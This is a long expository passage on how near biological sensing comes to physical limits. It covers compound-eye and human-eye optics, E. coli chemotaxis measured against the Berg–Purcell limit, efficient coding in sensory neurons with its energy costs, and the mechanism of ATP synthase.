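An eye also has to form an image. An insect's compound eye has to compromise between the blur of narrow lenses and the coarse sampling of wide ones, and we can calculate where the best compromise lies. Suppose the eye is a sphere of radius $R$ covered in lenses, or facets, of width $D$. Neighbouring facets point in directions that differ by an angle of $D/R$, and diffraction blurs each facet's view by about $\lambda/D$, where $\lambda$ is the wavelength of light. The sum of the two angles is smallest when

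$$\frac{d}{dD}\left(\frac{D}{R}+\frac{\lambda}{D}\right)=\frac{1}{R}-\frac{\lambda}{D^2}=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad D=\sqrt{\lambda R}.$$

A bee's eye is about 2.5 mm long. If we treat it as a sphere of that diameter, the best facet for green light of 0.5 micrometres is 25 micrometres wide, which is the typical width for a bee. The match is partly luck, because the eye isn't a sphere. In its flatter parts the radius is closer to 2.5 mm, and the formula gives 35 micrometres. But even there, a 25-micrometre facet would make the sum of the two angles only 6% larger than the best facet would, so the bee is still close to the best compromise.

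The formula also shows why compound eyes can't produce very sharp vision. Solving it for $R$ gives $R=D^2/\lambda$, so facets twice as wide need an eye with four times the radius. To match human resolution of about one arcminute (a sixtieth of a degree), a compound eye would need facets 1.7 mm wide and a radius of nearly six metres.

### The human eye at small and wide pupils

A human eye has one lens, so it avoids this problem. The smallest angle that a round opening of width $d$ can resolve is about $1.22\lambda/d$, where $\lambda$ is the wavelength of the light. For green light of 0.55 micrometres, this gives 1.15 arcminutes for a 2 mm pupil in bright light and 0.29 arcminutes for an 8 mm pupil in the dark. *Alignment conditions of the human eye for few-photon vision experiments* (van der Reep and Löffler, 2025) uses the 8 mm width for an eye adapted to the dark.

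The retina can only use this detail if its receptors are close enough together. Cones, the receptors for daylight, are about 2.5 micrometres apart at the centre of the retina. In the eye model that van der Reep and Löffler use, the retina lies about 17 mm behind the eye's optical centre, so neighbouring cones are 0.5 arcminutes apart. To register fine stripes, the eye needs at least one cone for each bright stripe and one for each dark stripe, which limits it to about 60 pairs of stripes per degree. Diffraction through a 2 mm pupil erases anything finer than about 63 pairs per degree, so packing the cones more tightly would gain almost nothing.

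With an 8 mm pupil, diffraction would allow detail four times finer than with a small pupil, but the image is no sharper because the outer parts of the cornea and lens focus light imperfectly. The eye's resolution is then at least four times coarser than the diffraction limit. Adaptive optics can correct these imperfections by measuring an eye's distortions and canceling them with a flexible mirror. This allows high-resolution images of the retina, as *Introduction to Quantum Ophthalmology* (2026) describes.

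However, better focus would help an animal little in the dark. The retina pools signals from about 1,000 rods, which together span about 20 arcminutes, much wider than the blur. The wide pupil lets in sixteen times as much light as the small one, which matters more than sharpness when light is scarce.

A perfect detector would count every photon that arrives. The human eye counts at most 3 to 40% of them, while the best superconducting detectors count more than 90%. The eye's sharpness roughly matches the diffraction limit through a 2 mm pupil, but it is at least four times worse than the limit through an 8 mm pupil. A well-made telescope lens of that width can reach the limit.

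## How accurately bacteria sense chemicals

A bacterium can only learn about a dissolved nutrient from the molecules that bump into it. These arrive at random, and the resulting counting noise limits how accurately it can measure a concentration. The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* gets about 1% of the information this limit allows, according to a team that measured it. *Physics of Chemoreception* (Berg and Purcell, 1977) had calculated the limit and concluded that *E. coli* comes close to it, and biophysicists repeated that conclusion for nearly fifty years before the measurement.

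### Runs and tumbles

*E. coli* can swim towards an attractive chemical, such as the amino acid aspartate, without steering. It swims in a roughly straight run for about a second, then tumbles briefly and sets off in a random new direction. If the concentration is rising, the cell waits longer before it tumbles, so runs up the gradient last longer than runs down it and the cell gradually drifts towards higher concentrations. This behaviour is called chemotaxis.

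The cell detects a rise by comparing the concentration now with the concentration a moment ago. When attractant molecules bind to receptors in its membrane, CheA, an enzyme attached to the receptors, becomes less active, and the cell becomes less likely to tumble. Over the next several seconds CheA returns to its usual activity even if the attractant stays, so the cell responds to changes in concentration more than to the concentration itself.

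A bacterium has to compare successive readings quickly, because collisions with water molecules turn it off course within a few seconds, after which its earlier readings refer to a direction it no longer faces. It also can't easily compare the concentrations at its front and back. A swimming cell that absorbed every molecule it met would catch more at the front just because it was moving. In one experiment that Berg and Purcell analysed, this false gradient would have been 600 times steeper than the real one.

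### The Berg–Purcell limit

Imagine a sphere of radius $a$ that absorbs every molecule that touches it, in still water where the concentration far away is $c$. Other molecules diffuse inwards to replace the ones it removes. Once the flow is steady, the same number of molecules per second, $J$, crosses every imaginary sphere of radius $r$ around the cell. Diffusion carries molecules across each unit of area at a rate equal to the steepness of the concentration times $D$, the diffusion constant, which measures how fast the molecules spread. Therefore

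$$J=4\pi r^2 D\,\frac{dc(r)}{dr}.$$

The concentration is zero at the sphere's surface and $c$ far away. Adding up the change between the two gives

$$c=\int_a^\infty \frac{J}{4\pi D r^2}\,dr=\frac{J}{4\pi D a},\qquad\text{so}\qquad J=4\pi Dac.$$

In time $T$ the sphere catches $N=4\pi DacT$ molecules on average. The relative error in its estimate of the concentration is one over the square root of that number:

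$$\frac{\delta c}{c}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{4\pi DacT}}.$$

Swimming hardly increases the number of molecules a cell catches, because the cell pushes aside the water in front of it along with the molecules in that water. At 30 micrometres per second, about *E. coli*'s top speed, it would catch only 2.5% more than if it stayed still.

Berg and Purcell also considered a perfect monitor, a sphere that lets molecules in and out freely and registers how many are inside at every moment. Its error is $\sqrt{3/(5\pi DacT)}$, about 1.5 times the absorber's, because it counts some molecules more than once. *Accuracy of direct gradient sensing by single cells* (Endres and Wingreen, 2009) compared an absorbing and a monitoring sphere for cells that do sense a gradient across their own bodies. A follow-up, *Accuracy of direct gradient sensing by cell-surface receptors* (2009), found that realistic receptors also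 lose accuracy when molecules leave and bind again.

A cell can sense chemicals well with receptors on only a small part of its surface, because a molecule that touches the surface tends to hit it many more times before diffusing away. On a cell of radius 1 micrometre, about 3,100 well-spaced binding sites, each 1 nanometre in radius, would cover less than a thousandth of the surface but catch half as many molecules as a fully absorbing one. The error for such a cell is $1/\sqrt{\pi DacT(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the share of receptors that are already occupied and can't bind another molecule. *Physical limits to biochemical signaling* (Bialek and Setayeshgar, 2005) added the noise from binding and release, which makes the total error larger. Even very fast receptors can't remove the part of the error that comes from diffusion.

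For a realistic example, take aspartate, with $D$ about 800 square micrometres per second, at a concentration of 1 micromolar, or 602 molecules per cubic micrometre. For a cell 0.8 micrometres in radius, one second gives

$$N=4\pi\times800\times0.8\times602\times1\approx4.8\text{ million}.$$

The table compares the resulting error with the errors of less favourable designs. The last design is an absorbing disc of radius $l$ on the cell's surface, which catches $4Dlc$ molecules per second.

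| Detector | Relative error after one second |
|---|---|
| Perfectly absorbing sphere | 0.045% |
| Perfect monitor | 0.070% |
| Receptors that catch half as much, half of them occupied | 0.13% |
| Absorbing disc, 60 nanometres in radius | 0.29% |

These errors are small, but so are the changes a bacterium has to detect. Suppose it swims at 20 micrometres per second straight up a gradient in which the concentration rises by 1% every 100 micrometres. It could compare the number of molecules it catches in the first and second halves of a one-second run. The average concentration is 0.1% higher in the second half, but the counting error on the difference is about 0.09% even for the perfectly absorbing sphere. An ideal cell could therefore only just tell from a single run whether it was moving up or down the gradient.

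### How bacteria became the standard example

Berg and Purcell did a similar calculation for published experiments in which bacteria had responded to known gradients. They found that an ideal cell would need a minimum of about 0.09 to 1.4 seconds to detect the change, depending on the experiment. Real runs last about a second. If cells needed much longer than that, each run would end before they could use the measurement. Berg and Purcell concluded that the design of the chemotaxis machinery "appears to be nearly optimum."

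Bacterial chemotaxis became the standard case of biology at a physical limit because the limit comes from a short formula whose quantities are all measurable, and the cell's behaviour seemed to need almost all the accuracy the formula permits. In their abstract, Bialek and Setayeshgar treat it as settled that noise from counting molecules directly limits bacterial chemotaxis, and they credit Berg and Purcell with showing this. Endres and Wingreen compared their theory with the movements of a slime mould, *Dictyostelium*, and suggested that this organism too operates near the limit.

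But Berg and Purcell had only calculated what an ideal cell could detect during a run, and assumed that a real cell must detect about as much in order to climb. They hadn't measured how accurately a real bacterium senses anything. Its surface could catch plenty of molecules while the machinery inside loses most of the information they provide, just as a camera with a sharp lens but a bad sensor takes poor photographs. Researchers measured how well rods actually perform by recording their responses to single photons, but the equivalent measurement in bacteria took much longer.

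Bacteria pack their chemotaxis receptors into dense clusters, but Berg and Purcell had reasoned that a nearly optimal cell would spread its receptors widely over its surface, since crowded receptors compete for the same molecules. This mismatch was an early sign that bacterial sensing might not be nearly optimal.

### How much information a cell gathers

Climbing a chemical gradient depends on how fast the concentration is changing at each moment. In *E. coli chemotaxis is information-limited*, Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2021) calculated how many bits per second the activity of the enzyme CheA conveys about that rate of change. CheA's activity is one of the first places where a signal appears inside the cell.

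This took three kinds of measurement. The team first tracked swimming bacteria to find what concentration changes they would meet in a gradient. They then stuck 442 cells to glass and repeatedly raised and lowered the attractant concentration by 10% to measure the typical response. Two proteins in these cells bind to each other more when CheA is active. Both carried fluorescent labels, so the colour of their light showed CheA's activity. Finally, the team watched 262 cells in a constant concentration to measure how much CheA's activity fluctuated without a signal.

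The information rate was 0.22 bits per second times the square of the gradient's steepness, measured per millimetre. That is about 0.002 bits per second in the worked example's gradient (0.1 per millimetre) and 0.035 in the steepest gradient tested (0.4 per millimetre). A cell would need about one bit per second to know before every tumble whether it was heading up or down the gradient.

The bacteria climb anyway, because a slight bias adds up over many runs. Mattingly and colleagues also derived the fastest climb that a given amount of information permits:

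$$\frac{v_d}{v_0}\le F\sqrt{\frac{I\ln2}{12D_r}}.$$

Here $v_d$ is the speed at which the cell drifts up the gradient, $v_0$ is its swimming speed, $I$ is its information rate in bits per second, and $D_r$ is the rate at which collisions with water turn it. $F$ depends on how the cell runs and tumbles, and was about 0.53 for a typical cell. At an information rate of 0.01 bits per second, a cell could climb the gradient at about 6% of its swimming speed.

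The team then filmed *E. coli* in real gradients. The bacteria climbed at about 66% of the maximum speed possible with the information they had, which is close to the limit. But that limit takes the amount of information as given, so it doesn't show whether a better sensor could have collected more from the same molecules.

### How much it could gather

*Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules* (Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Physics*, January 2026) compares the information in CheA's activity with the information in the arriving molecules. For the physical limit, it uses an absorbing disc 60 nanometres in radius, about the size of the cell's receptor cluster.

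In shallow gradients the limit depends on a signal-to-noise ratio,

$$\gamma=2rg^2\sigma_v^2\tau^3,$$

where $r$ is the number of molecules arriving per second, $g$ the steepness of the gradient, $\sigma_v$ the typical speed along it and $\tau$ the time for which the cell keeps its direction. The formula follows from counting noise. While the cell keeps its direction, the concentration changes by a fraction of about $g\sigma_v\tau$. It meets $r\tau$ molecules in that time, so its relative error is $1/\sqrt{r\tau}$. The square of the change divided by the error is $rg^2\sigma_v^2\tau^3$, and the exact calculation supplies the factor of two.

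A cell can get at most about $\gamma/(4\tau\ln2)$ bits per second from the disc. For aspartate at 1 micromolar, about 120,000 molecules arrive per second, and the team measured $\sigma_v^2$ as 146 square micrometres per second squared and $\tau$ as 1.19 seconds. If the concentration rises by 1% every 200 micrometres, $\gamma$ is 0.15 and the limit is about 0.045 bits per second. A typical *E. coli* gets about 1.4% of that, or 0.0006 bits per second.

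That 1.4% was the best result in very shallow gradients, and the share was lower when the team used ten times more or ten times less aspartate. It rose to about 10% in a gradient of 0.4 per millimetre, where the signal is so strong that an ideal sensor can gain little more information and a poor one can narrow the gap without improving. The team also estimated that the best 5% of cells come about five times closer to the limit than a typical cell, assuming that traits measured in different cells vary independently.

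The loss of climbing speed is smaller than the loss of information, because speed grows only as the square root of information. An ideal cell with the same swimming style would climb about eight times faster than *E. coli* in the shallowest gradients and about three times faster in the steepest one tested. The team's simulations matched this square-root rule.

Simulated bacteria climbed gradients even when $\gamma$ was 0.15. Berg and Purcell's 1977 argument was flawed because it required the cell to detect the gradient reliably within a single run, which in the new notation means a $\gamma$ above 5.3. A cell can misjudge its direction in a large share of its runs and still make progress on average, so we can infer little from bacteria's ability to climb gradients about how close their sensors are to the limit.

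Some of the choices behind the 1.4% figure favour the bacterium. One is to compare it with a 60-nanometre disc rather than a perfectly absorbing sphere the size of the whole cell. The sphere would catch about 40 times as many molecules, which would make the shortfall in shallow gradients roughly 3,000-fold instead of 70-fold. The fluorescent labels also respond too slowly to show the fastest fluctuations in CheA, so the team assumed the least noise there that physics permits. On the other hand, the limit assumes a sensor that never counts the same molecule twice, and it would be somewhat lower for a sensor that did.

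Like *E. coli*, the marine bacterium *Vibrio ordalii* may be further from the physical limit than earlier work suggested. In 2019 Brumley and colleagues estimated that it came within a factor of about six of the limit. Their model treated each tenth of a second as a separate measurement, but *V. ordalii* keeps its direction for about 0.45 seconds, and an ideal cell would average over that whole time. Mattingly and colleagues calculate that correcting for this puts *V. ordalii* about 90 times further from the limit than the 2019 estimate did.

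### What may explain the gap

The cell loses most of the information internally. The activity of the signaling protein CheA drifts up and down over about ten seconds even when the chemical concentration is constant, and this drift is much larger than the fluctuations that arriving molecules cause. It is harder to explain why evolution left so much internal noise.

Amplification may be one source of noise in bacterial sensing. The receptors and enzymes in a cluster influence their neighbours, so a few bound molecules can change the activity of many enzymes. The cell may need this to make a faint signal stand out from noise in the motors that turn its flagella, but linked enzymes can also switch together by chance. *Bacterial sensors poised at criticality* (Yuan, 2026) describes evidence that the clusters operate near a critical point, where small influences spread easily through the group.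 Differences within the cluster keep its response fast while its sensitivity stays high. If this is right, some of the noise may be a side effect of the amplification, though the finding doesn't show how much.

The same cluster also holds receptors for several kinds of amino acids, sugars and peptides, which weakens its response to any one of them, and it must work over a wide range of concentrations. *E. coli* may gain more from staying where food is plentiful than from climbing gradients quickly. A more accurate sensor might also use more energy than the added accuracy is worth. In addition, researchers have long selected the laboratory strains used in these experiments for migrating in groups, which create gradients so steep that a poor sensor is good enough.

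In *Is E. coli good at chemotaxis?*, a commentary on the new measurements, Endres (2026) finds them compelling but suggests that cells may not need more information. He cites Brumley and colleagues' finding that climbing speed varied by only a few percent over a wide range of noise. This result is hard to reconcile with the square-root rule, though Brumley's team studied another species in changing gradients. He adds that some noise may help bacteria by producing occasional very long runs, which spread them between scattered patches of food. He wants detailed simulations of the cell's biochemistry as an independent test, since the new work relies mainly on information theory.

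Under these explanations, *E. coli* could be near its constrained optimum and still be just as far from the physical limit. Mattingly and colleagues propose narrowing the explanations down by measuring the whole information rate in single cells and in mutants. If even one cell came close to the limit, the cell's materials couldn't be what limits the others, and the likelier reason would be competing tasks or the resources that better sensing requires. They also call for a "recalibration of expectations" about how closely biology approaches physical limits in general.

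In shallow gradients, *E. coli* gets at most about 1.4% of the information available at its receptor cluster. As a result, it climbs these gradients about eight times more slowly than an ideal cell would.

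## How much information early sensory neurons carry

*E. coli* loses most of its information after molecules reach its receptors. In eyes and ears, neurons pass on what the detectors register, and according to the *efficient coding* hypothesis they carry about as much information about natural stimuli as their noise and energy budget allow. The hypothesis has passed some demanding tests, but most of them compare the information a neuron carries with the capacity of its own output. That is an easier standard to meet than the one used for *E. coli*, which is the information available at the receptors.

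### Barlow's hypothesis

In *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages*, Barlow (1961) asked about the purpose of sensory relays, the places where one neuron passes signals to another. He thought that studying relays without knowing their purpose was like studying a wing without knowing that birds fly. His main proposal was that relays recode messages to reduce their *redundancy*, the share of a channel's capacity that a message leaves unused, while losing little information.

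If the 26 letters and the space were equally common and independent, each character of written English would carry about 4.76 bits. Each actually carries about 1.4 bits, so English is about 70% redundant. Atick (1992), in *Could information theory provide an ecological theory of sensory processing?*, attributes about 15 percentage points of this to some letters being more common than others, and 55 to links between letters, such as H often following T. Natural images are even more redundant, at over 90% by some estimates, mainly because neighbouring points tend to look alike.

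Most neurons send signals over long distances as *spikes*, brief electrical pulses that are all the same. Barlow divided time into short slots that each contain a spike or don't. If a fibre has $n$ slots per second and a spike fills each one with probability $q$, its capacity in bits per second is

$$C=n\left[q\log_2\frac{1}{q}+(1-q)\log_2\frac{1}{1-q}\right].$$

Capacity is highest when spikes fill half the slots, but neurons usually fire less often. Barlow therefore expected relays to save spikes by using the fewest for the most common messages. Suppose two input fibres fire together 70% of the time, the first fires alone 15% of the time, the second fires alone 10%, and neither fires the remaining 5%. Copying the inputs averages 1.65 spikes per message. A relay that stays silent for the most common message and uses two spikes only for the rarest averages 0.35, and the receiver can still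 tell all four messages apart.

Barlow assumed noiseless neurons, and he called his assumptions too simple. Real neurons are noisy, so later researchers had to work out which code is best when some of the signal gets lost.

### The best response curve for one neuron

Consider a neuron that responds to a stimulus $s$ with an output $r$ between 0 and $r_{\max}$, where a stronger stimulus always gives a larger output. The information it transmits is the *entropy* of its output (how varied the output is, in bits) minus the entropy that remains when the stimulus is fixed, which is noise:

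$$I=H(r)-H(r\mid s).$$

If the noise is small and equal at every output level, the second term is the same for every response curve, so the neuron transmits the most information when $H(r)$ is as large as possible. For an output with a limited range, this happens when the neuron uses every level equally often. A neuron with eight distinguishable levels can carry three bits. If half of all stimuli produced the same level and the rest were spread evenly over the other seven, it would carry only 2.4 bits.

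Equal use means that the probability of an output between $r$ and $r+dr$ is $dr/r_{\max}$. This has to equal the probability $p(s)\,ds$ of the stimuli that produce it, so

$$\frac{dr}{ds}=r_{\max}\,p(s),\qquad\text{and}\qquad r(s)=r_{\max}\int_{-\infty}^{s}p(s')\,ds'.$$

The integral is the cumulative distribution of the stimuli, or the share weaker than $s$. The best curve is therefore steeper where stimuli are more common.

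Laughlin (1981), in *A Simple Coding Procedure Enhances a Neuron's Information Capacity*, tested this in cells of the fly's eye that receive signals directly from the light receptors and respond with a graded voltage instead of spikes. He measured how often different contrasts occur in natural scenes, then recorded how strongly the cells responded to each contrast. The response curve approximately followed the cumulative distribution of contrasts in the scenes. Once the responses are scaled to run from 0 to 1, the scenes alone determine the predicted curve, so there was little room to tune the fit.

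The best curve depends on the goal, though. Suppose the fly needs the smallest average squared error in its estimate of contrast, and the noise is again equal at every level. The error at $s$ is inversely proportional to the slope of the curve there, and the best slope is then proportional to $p(s)^{1/3}$ instead of $p(s)$. For a bell-shaped distribution of contrasts, that curve is about 1.7 times less steep in the middle. A cell that matches Laughlin's prediction therefore has a larger average squared error than necessary. Natural selection favors flies that survive and breed, which may require neither the most bits nor the smallest squared error.

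*Retinal processing of natural scenes* (2025) lists four things that any efficient-coding prediction must specify: a goal, a penalty or limit, the statistics of natural inputs, and the kind of function the neuron can compute. Choosing any of them after seeing the data makes a good match less impressive. Laughlin's test is strong partly because he measured the input statistics directly.

### Filters in the retina and features in the cortex

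Laughlin's curve removes the redundancy that comes from using some levels more than others. Joseph Atick and Norman Redlich looked at the larger part, the similarity between neighbouring points. An image can be broken down into patterns of stripes, from coarse to fine. If $f$ is the number of stripes per degree, the power of natural images falls roughly as $1/f^2$, so most of it is in coarse patterns. A filter that multiplies each pattern by $K(f)$ changes its power by $K(f)^2$. To give every pattern equal power and so remove the correlations between points, a step known as *whitening*, the filter needs

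$$\frac{K(f)^2}{f^2}=\text{constant},\qquad\text{so}\qquad K(f)\propto f.$$

The filter should therefore boost fine detail, but only where the signal is stronger than the noise, because boosting even finer detail would fill the output with noise. The best filter's gain rises with $f$, peaks and then falls. A cell can produce such a filter by adding the light at the centre of its *receptive field*, the part of the scene that affects it, and subtracting the light from the surround. In dim light, counting noise is larger relative to the signal, so the peak should move towards coarser detail and the surround should weaken.

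Atick reports that filters derived in this way are close to those in the retina. Physiologists already knew that many retinal cells had a centre and a surround, so the theory explained that layout rather than predicting it. Researchers had measured the image statistics independently, but the amount of noise and the blur of the eye have to come from other data or from fitting. The change between bright and dim light is a better test because one principle has to account for both conditions.

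Vystrčilová, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial Adaptation of Primate Retinal Ganglion Cells Between Artificial and Natural Stimuli*, tested the prediction in two retinas from marmoset monkeys. They recorded from 172 cells while showing the tissue random flicker and then natural movies, and fitted a model of each cell's receptive field for each stimulus. Neighbouring points are correlated in the movies but not in the flicker, so the theory predicts stronger surrounds for the movies. All four groups of cells did have stronger surrounds for the movies, but the researchers calculated that these surrounds substantially whitened the movies in only one group, the ON parasol cells. Those cells whitened the movies even with the receptive fields estimated from flicker. Two retinas are a small sample, but the result shows that a receptive field of the right general shape isn't enough to confirm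 the theory.

Bruno Olshausen and David Field extended the approach to the visual cortex in 1996. They had a computer search for a set of features $\phi_i$ from which it could rebuild small patches of natural photographs, using only a few features for each patch. The computer minimized

$$\sum_{\text{pixels}}\Bigl(\text{patch}-\sum_i a_i\phi_i\Bigr)^2+\lambda\sum_i S(a_i),$$

where $a_i$ is how strongly a patch uses feature $i$, $S$ is a penalty for using it, and $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts. Most of the resulting features were small, striped patches with a particular orientation. As *The Information-Theoretic Imperative* (2025) notes, they resemble the receptive fields of cells in the first visual area of the cortex. Nobody had fitted the features to recordings from neurons. The researchers did choose the penalty and the number of features, however, and they already knew what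 cortical cells respond to. The resemblance supports the idea that the cortex uses a sparse code, but it gives no figure for how close that code is to the best one.

### How much of a spike train carries information

Researchers can measure how much information a neuron's spikes carry without assuming what the neuron is for. Strong, Koberle and colleagues (1998), in *Entropy and Information in Neural Spike Trains*, recorded from H1, a fly neuron that responds to horizontal motion across the field of view and helps the fly steer. The fly was held still while it watched a pattern of vertical bars move left and right at random. The team divided the recording into 3-millisecond slots and counted how often each sequence of spikes and gaps occurred.

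H1's spike sequences had a total entropy of 157 bits per second over the whole recording. The team then showed the same movement many times. Any variation among the responses to identical movements had to be noise, and subtracting its entropy left 78 bits per second of information about the stimulus, or 1.8 bits per spike. About 50% of the entropy of H1's spikes therefore carried information about the stimulus. This share stayed about the same whether the team timed spikes to within 2 milliseconds or counted them over 800 milliseconds, so the exact timing of the spikes carried information too.

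For a neuron that fires 40 times per second, Barlow's formula gives a capacity of just under 180 bits per second with these slots. H1's total entropy is close to that, so its firing pattern is nearly as varied as its firing rate allows. The information H1 carries falls short of this capacity mostly because of noise.

These figures are hard to measure. In a tenth of a second H1 can produce roughly 200,000 likely sequences, and seeing each one even once would take hours. Strong and colleagues extrapolated from shorter sequences and checked the results against separate upper and lower bounds. In *Entropy and information in neural spike trains*, Nemenman, Bialek and de Ruyter van Steveninck call reliable entropy estimation the major problem in this kind of analysis. Too few repeats make the noise look smaller than it is and the neuron look more efficient.

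How close a sensory neuron comes to its limit also depends on the stimulus. Rieke, Bodnar and Bialek studied frogs' auditory fibres, which carry signals from the ear to the brain. In *Naturalistic stimuli increase the rate and efficiency of information transmission* (1995), they report that the fibres carried two to six times as much information per second about sounds with a natural mix of frequencies as about broadband noise. With the natural mix, the information reached up to 90% of the limit set by the spikes.

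*Spike-timing precision underlies the coding efficiency of auditory receptor neurons* suggests one way this can happen. In grasshoppers' ears, some features of the sound triggered spikes whose timing varied by as little as 0.15 milliseconds between repeats. Sounds with these features lowered the noise in the spikes but hardly changed their total entropy. To learn much about evolution from an efficiency figure, researchers should therefore use a stimulus that resembles what the animal meets in its own life. The striped pattern shown to H1 is quite artificial, so the neuron's 50% efficiency may differ from its efficiency in flight.

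Even a neuron that uses a high share of its spike entropy to carry information may discard most of the information it receives. The pattern used to test H1 covered 3,762 light receptors, and a single receptor in a large fly can carry around 1,000 bits per second in daylight. H1 discards nearly everything except the horizontal motion useful for steering. Converting a signal into spikes can also lose information. In *The efficiency of sensory information coding by mechanoreceptor neurons* (1997), the graded voltage of a neuron that senses mechanical force had a capacity of more than 2,000 bits per second, but its spikes had a capacity of only about 200. A later neuron that used all the information in those spikes would still miss about 90% of what the voltage could carry.

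The information a light receptor carries can be compared with the information available in the light. Niven, Anderson and Laughlin (2007), in *Fly Photoreceptors Demonstrate Energy-Information Trade-Offs in Neural Coding*, recorded from the same type of receptor in four species of fly. In dim light, with 100 to 1,000 detected photons per second, all four carried almost the same amount of information despite large differences in cell size. This suggests that the random arrival of photons set the limit and that the cells added little noise of their own. In bright light, the rate ranged from about 200 bits per second in the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* to about 1,100 in a flesh fly. At these light levels the cells themselves set the limit, and those that used more energy carried more information.

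### The energy cost of a bit

Cells power most of their work with a molecule called ATP, which releases energy when it breaks down. Laughlin, de Ruyter van Steveninck and Anderson estimated in 1998 how much ATP a blowfly's eye uses to transmit information. BioNumbers' *Number of ATP hydrolysed to transmit a bit at a chemical synapse* gives their figure as 10,000 molecules for one bit at one synapse. Schreiber, Machens and colleagues (2002), who include Laughlin, cite the same study for more than 100,000, so the figure is uncertain by at least a factor of ten. Light receptors use far more per bit. Niven and colleagues estimate that a blowfly receptor in bright light uses 7 billion ATP molecules per second to carry about 955 bits, or roughly 7 million per bit. All these estimates are several orders of magnitude above the thermodynamic minimum.

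When energy is this expensive, the code that carries the most information is usually not the best use of the budget. Take Barlow's fibre again, and suppose that each slot costs one unit of energy to keep the cell ready and each spike costs another $c$ units. The information per unit of energy is the number of bits per slot divided by $1+cq$. Setting its derivative to zero gives a simple condition for the best $q$:

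$$q=(1-q)^{1+c}.$$

If a spike uses no more energy than a silent time slot, a fibre carries the most information per unit of energy by firing in half its slots, which also maximizes its total information. If a spike uses 100 times as much energy as a silent slot, the fibre should fire in only about 3% of them.

| Chance of a spike | Bits per slot | Energy per slot | Bits per unit of energy |
|---|---|---|---|
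| 50% | 1.00 | 51 | 0.020 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 11 | 0.043 |
| 3.3% | 0.21 | 4.3 | 0.049 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 2 | 0.040 |

At a firing rate of 3.3%, the fibre carries only a fifth of the information it could, but about two and a half times as many bits per unit of energy. Judged by information alone, the cell would seem to perform badly. Firing even less often would also waste energy, because the cell uses energy to stay ready even when it isn't firing.

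That fixed energy use is large in real cells, as the four species' receptors used about a fifth as much energy in complete darkness as in full daylight. Niven and colleagues also found that a receptor's total energy use rose roughly as its highest information rate to the power 1.7, so a receptor with twice the capacity would use about 3.2 times the energy. They regard the exponent as preliminary because it comes from only four species. If it holds, an animal with more capacity than it needs uses much more energy, and selection should favour receptors that are just good enough for the way it lives. The fruit fly's receptor carries about a fifth as much information as the flesh fly's, but it could still be close to the optimum under its constraints.

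Barlow later concluded, in *Redundancy reduction revisited*, that his original hypothesis was right to draw attention to redundancy but overemphasized compression and saving neurons. He now thought redundancy mattered mainly because the brain has to know which events tend to occur together to decide what to do.

### Does an efficient code require efficient learning?

An efficient code has to match the statistics of the world, but natural selection can build those statistics into the eye over many generations, without the animal having to learn them. The match is then evidence about evolution rather than about how well the animal learns. Laughlin's experiment doesn't show how much of the fly's response curve was inherited.

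Other codes change within a lifetime, some within seconds. H1 adjusts how strongly it responds as the spread of speeds in front of the fly changes, and experiments show that this keeps its information rate high. *Adaptation optimizes sensory encoding for future stimuli*, published in 2025, measured how accurately people distinguished stimuli after looking at an unchanging one for a long time. Their accuracy shifted to favour what they were likely to see next, as estimated from the images that reach people's eyes in everyday life. *The tilt illusion arises from an efficient reallocation of neural coding resources*, also from 2025, examined a more stable match between coding and environment. Both behavioural and neural measurements showed greater precision for vertical and horizontal lines, which are the most common orientations in photographs. Evolution, development or experience could each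 have produced that match.

Adaptation of this kind is a limited form of learning. A circuit that can only change its sensitivity has to estimate very little about the world, and evolution may have supplied both the setting to adjust and the rule for adjusting it. Learning a language or how to use a new tool, by contrast, requires finding patterns that no ancestor's circuits evolved to detect.

Efficient codes could still make such learning easier. Barlow argued in 1961 that an animal looking for a signal of reward or danger can't examine every combination of inputs, and that a code which sorts messages by how common they are narrows the search. Atick similarly argues that to notice that two events now go together, an animal has to know how often they would coincide by chance. With 20 features that can each be present or absent, there are about a million combinations to keep track of. If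 the features are independent, the animal needs only their 20 separate probabilities, because the probability of any combination is the product of the separate ones.

This would improve the brain's sample efficiency by giving its learning algorithm better inputs, but it wouldn't show that the algorithm uses them well or that the brain needed little experience to acquire the code. Olshausen and Field's features don't show this either, since a computer found them with a procedure that the brain may not use. To judge the learning, researchers would have to measure how much experience an animal needs to reach an efficient code and compare that with the least any learner would need. None of the experiments on transmission did this.

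With favourable stimuli, the best-studied sensory neurons transmit about 50 to 90% of the information their spike trains could carry, so by that measure they could transmit at most about twice as much.

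## Molecular machines and ordinary enzymes

ATP synthase, a rotating protein machine in virtually all cells, makes most of the ATP that neurons use. One part of it converts energy with almost no loss under the right conditions, which is why Yudkowsky contrasts it with the brain. ATP synthase is also an *enzyme*, a protein that speeds up a chemical reaction, and most enzymes work thousands of times below their physical limit.

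### How ATP synthase makes ATP

ATP synthase consists of two motors joined by a shaft. One motor, Fo, sits in a membrane, and the other, F1, sticks out of it. Cells use energy from food or light to pump protons (hydrogen ions) across the membrane, and the protons flow back through Fo. *Structure of a bacterial ATP synthase* describes how they cross through two half-channels that don't line up. A proton enters the first, binds to a ring of identical subunits, travels round with the ring and leaves through the second. This turns the ring and the shaft attached to it, while an outer stalk keeps the body of F1 still.

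F1 has three sites that make ATP from two smaller molecules, ADP and phosphate. The shaft is lopsided, so as it turns it pushes each site through a series of shapes that bind the ingredients, join them and release the ATP. Each third of a turn produces one ATP. *Molecular mechanism and energetics of coupling between substrate binding and product release* (Badocha, Wieczór and colleagues, 2023) examines one way the machine avoids wasting energy. The energy released when ADP binds at one site helps to push ATP out of another, instead of escaping as heat.

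In a heat-loving *Bacillus*, the ring has ten subunits, so a full turn should take ten protons and make three ATPs. *Perfect chemomechanical coupling of FoF1-ATP synthase* (2017) reports that the enzyme keeps to this ratio. If an ATP stores 48 kilojoules per mole, each proton has to supply at least 14.4 kilojoules per mole, or about 150 millivolts across the membrane. Below that voltage, the enzyme can't make ATP and may run backwards, using ATP to pump protons.

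### What "near 100 percent" means

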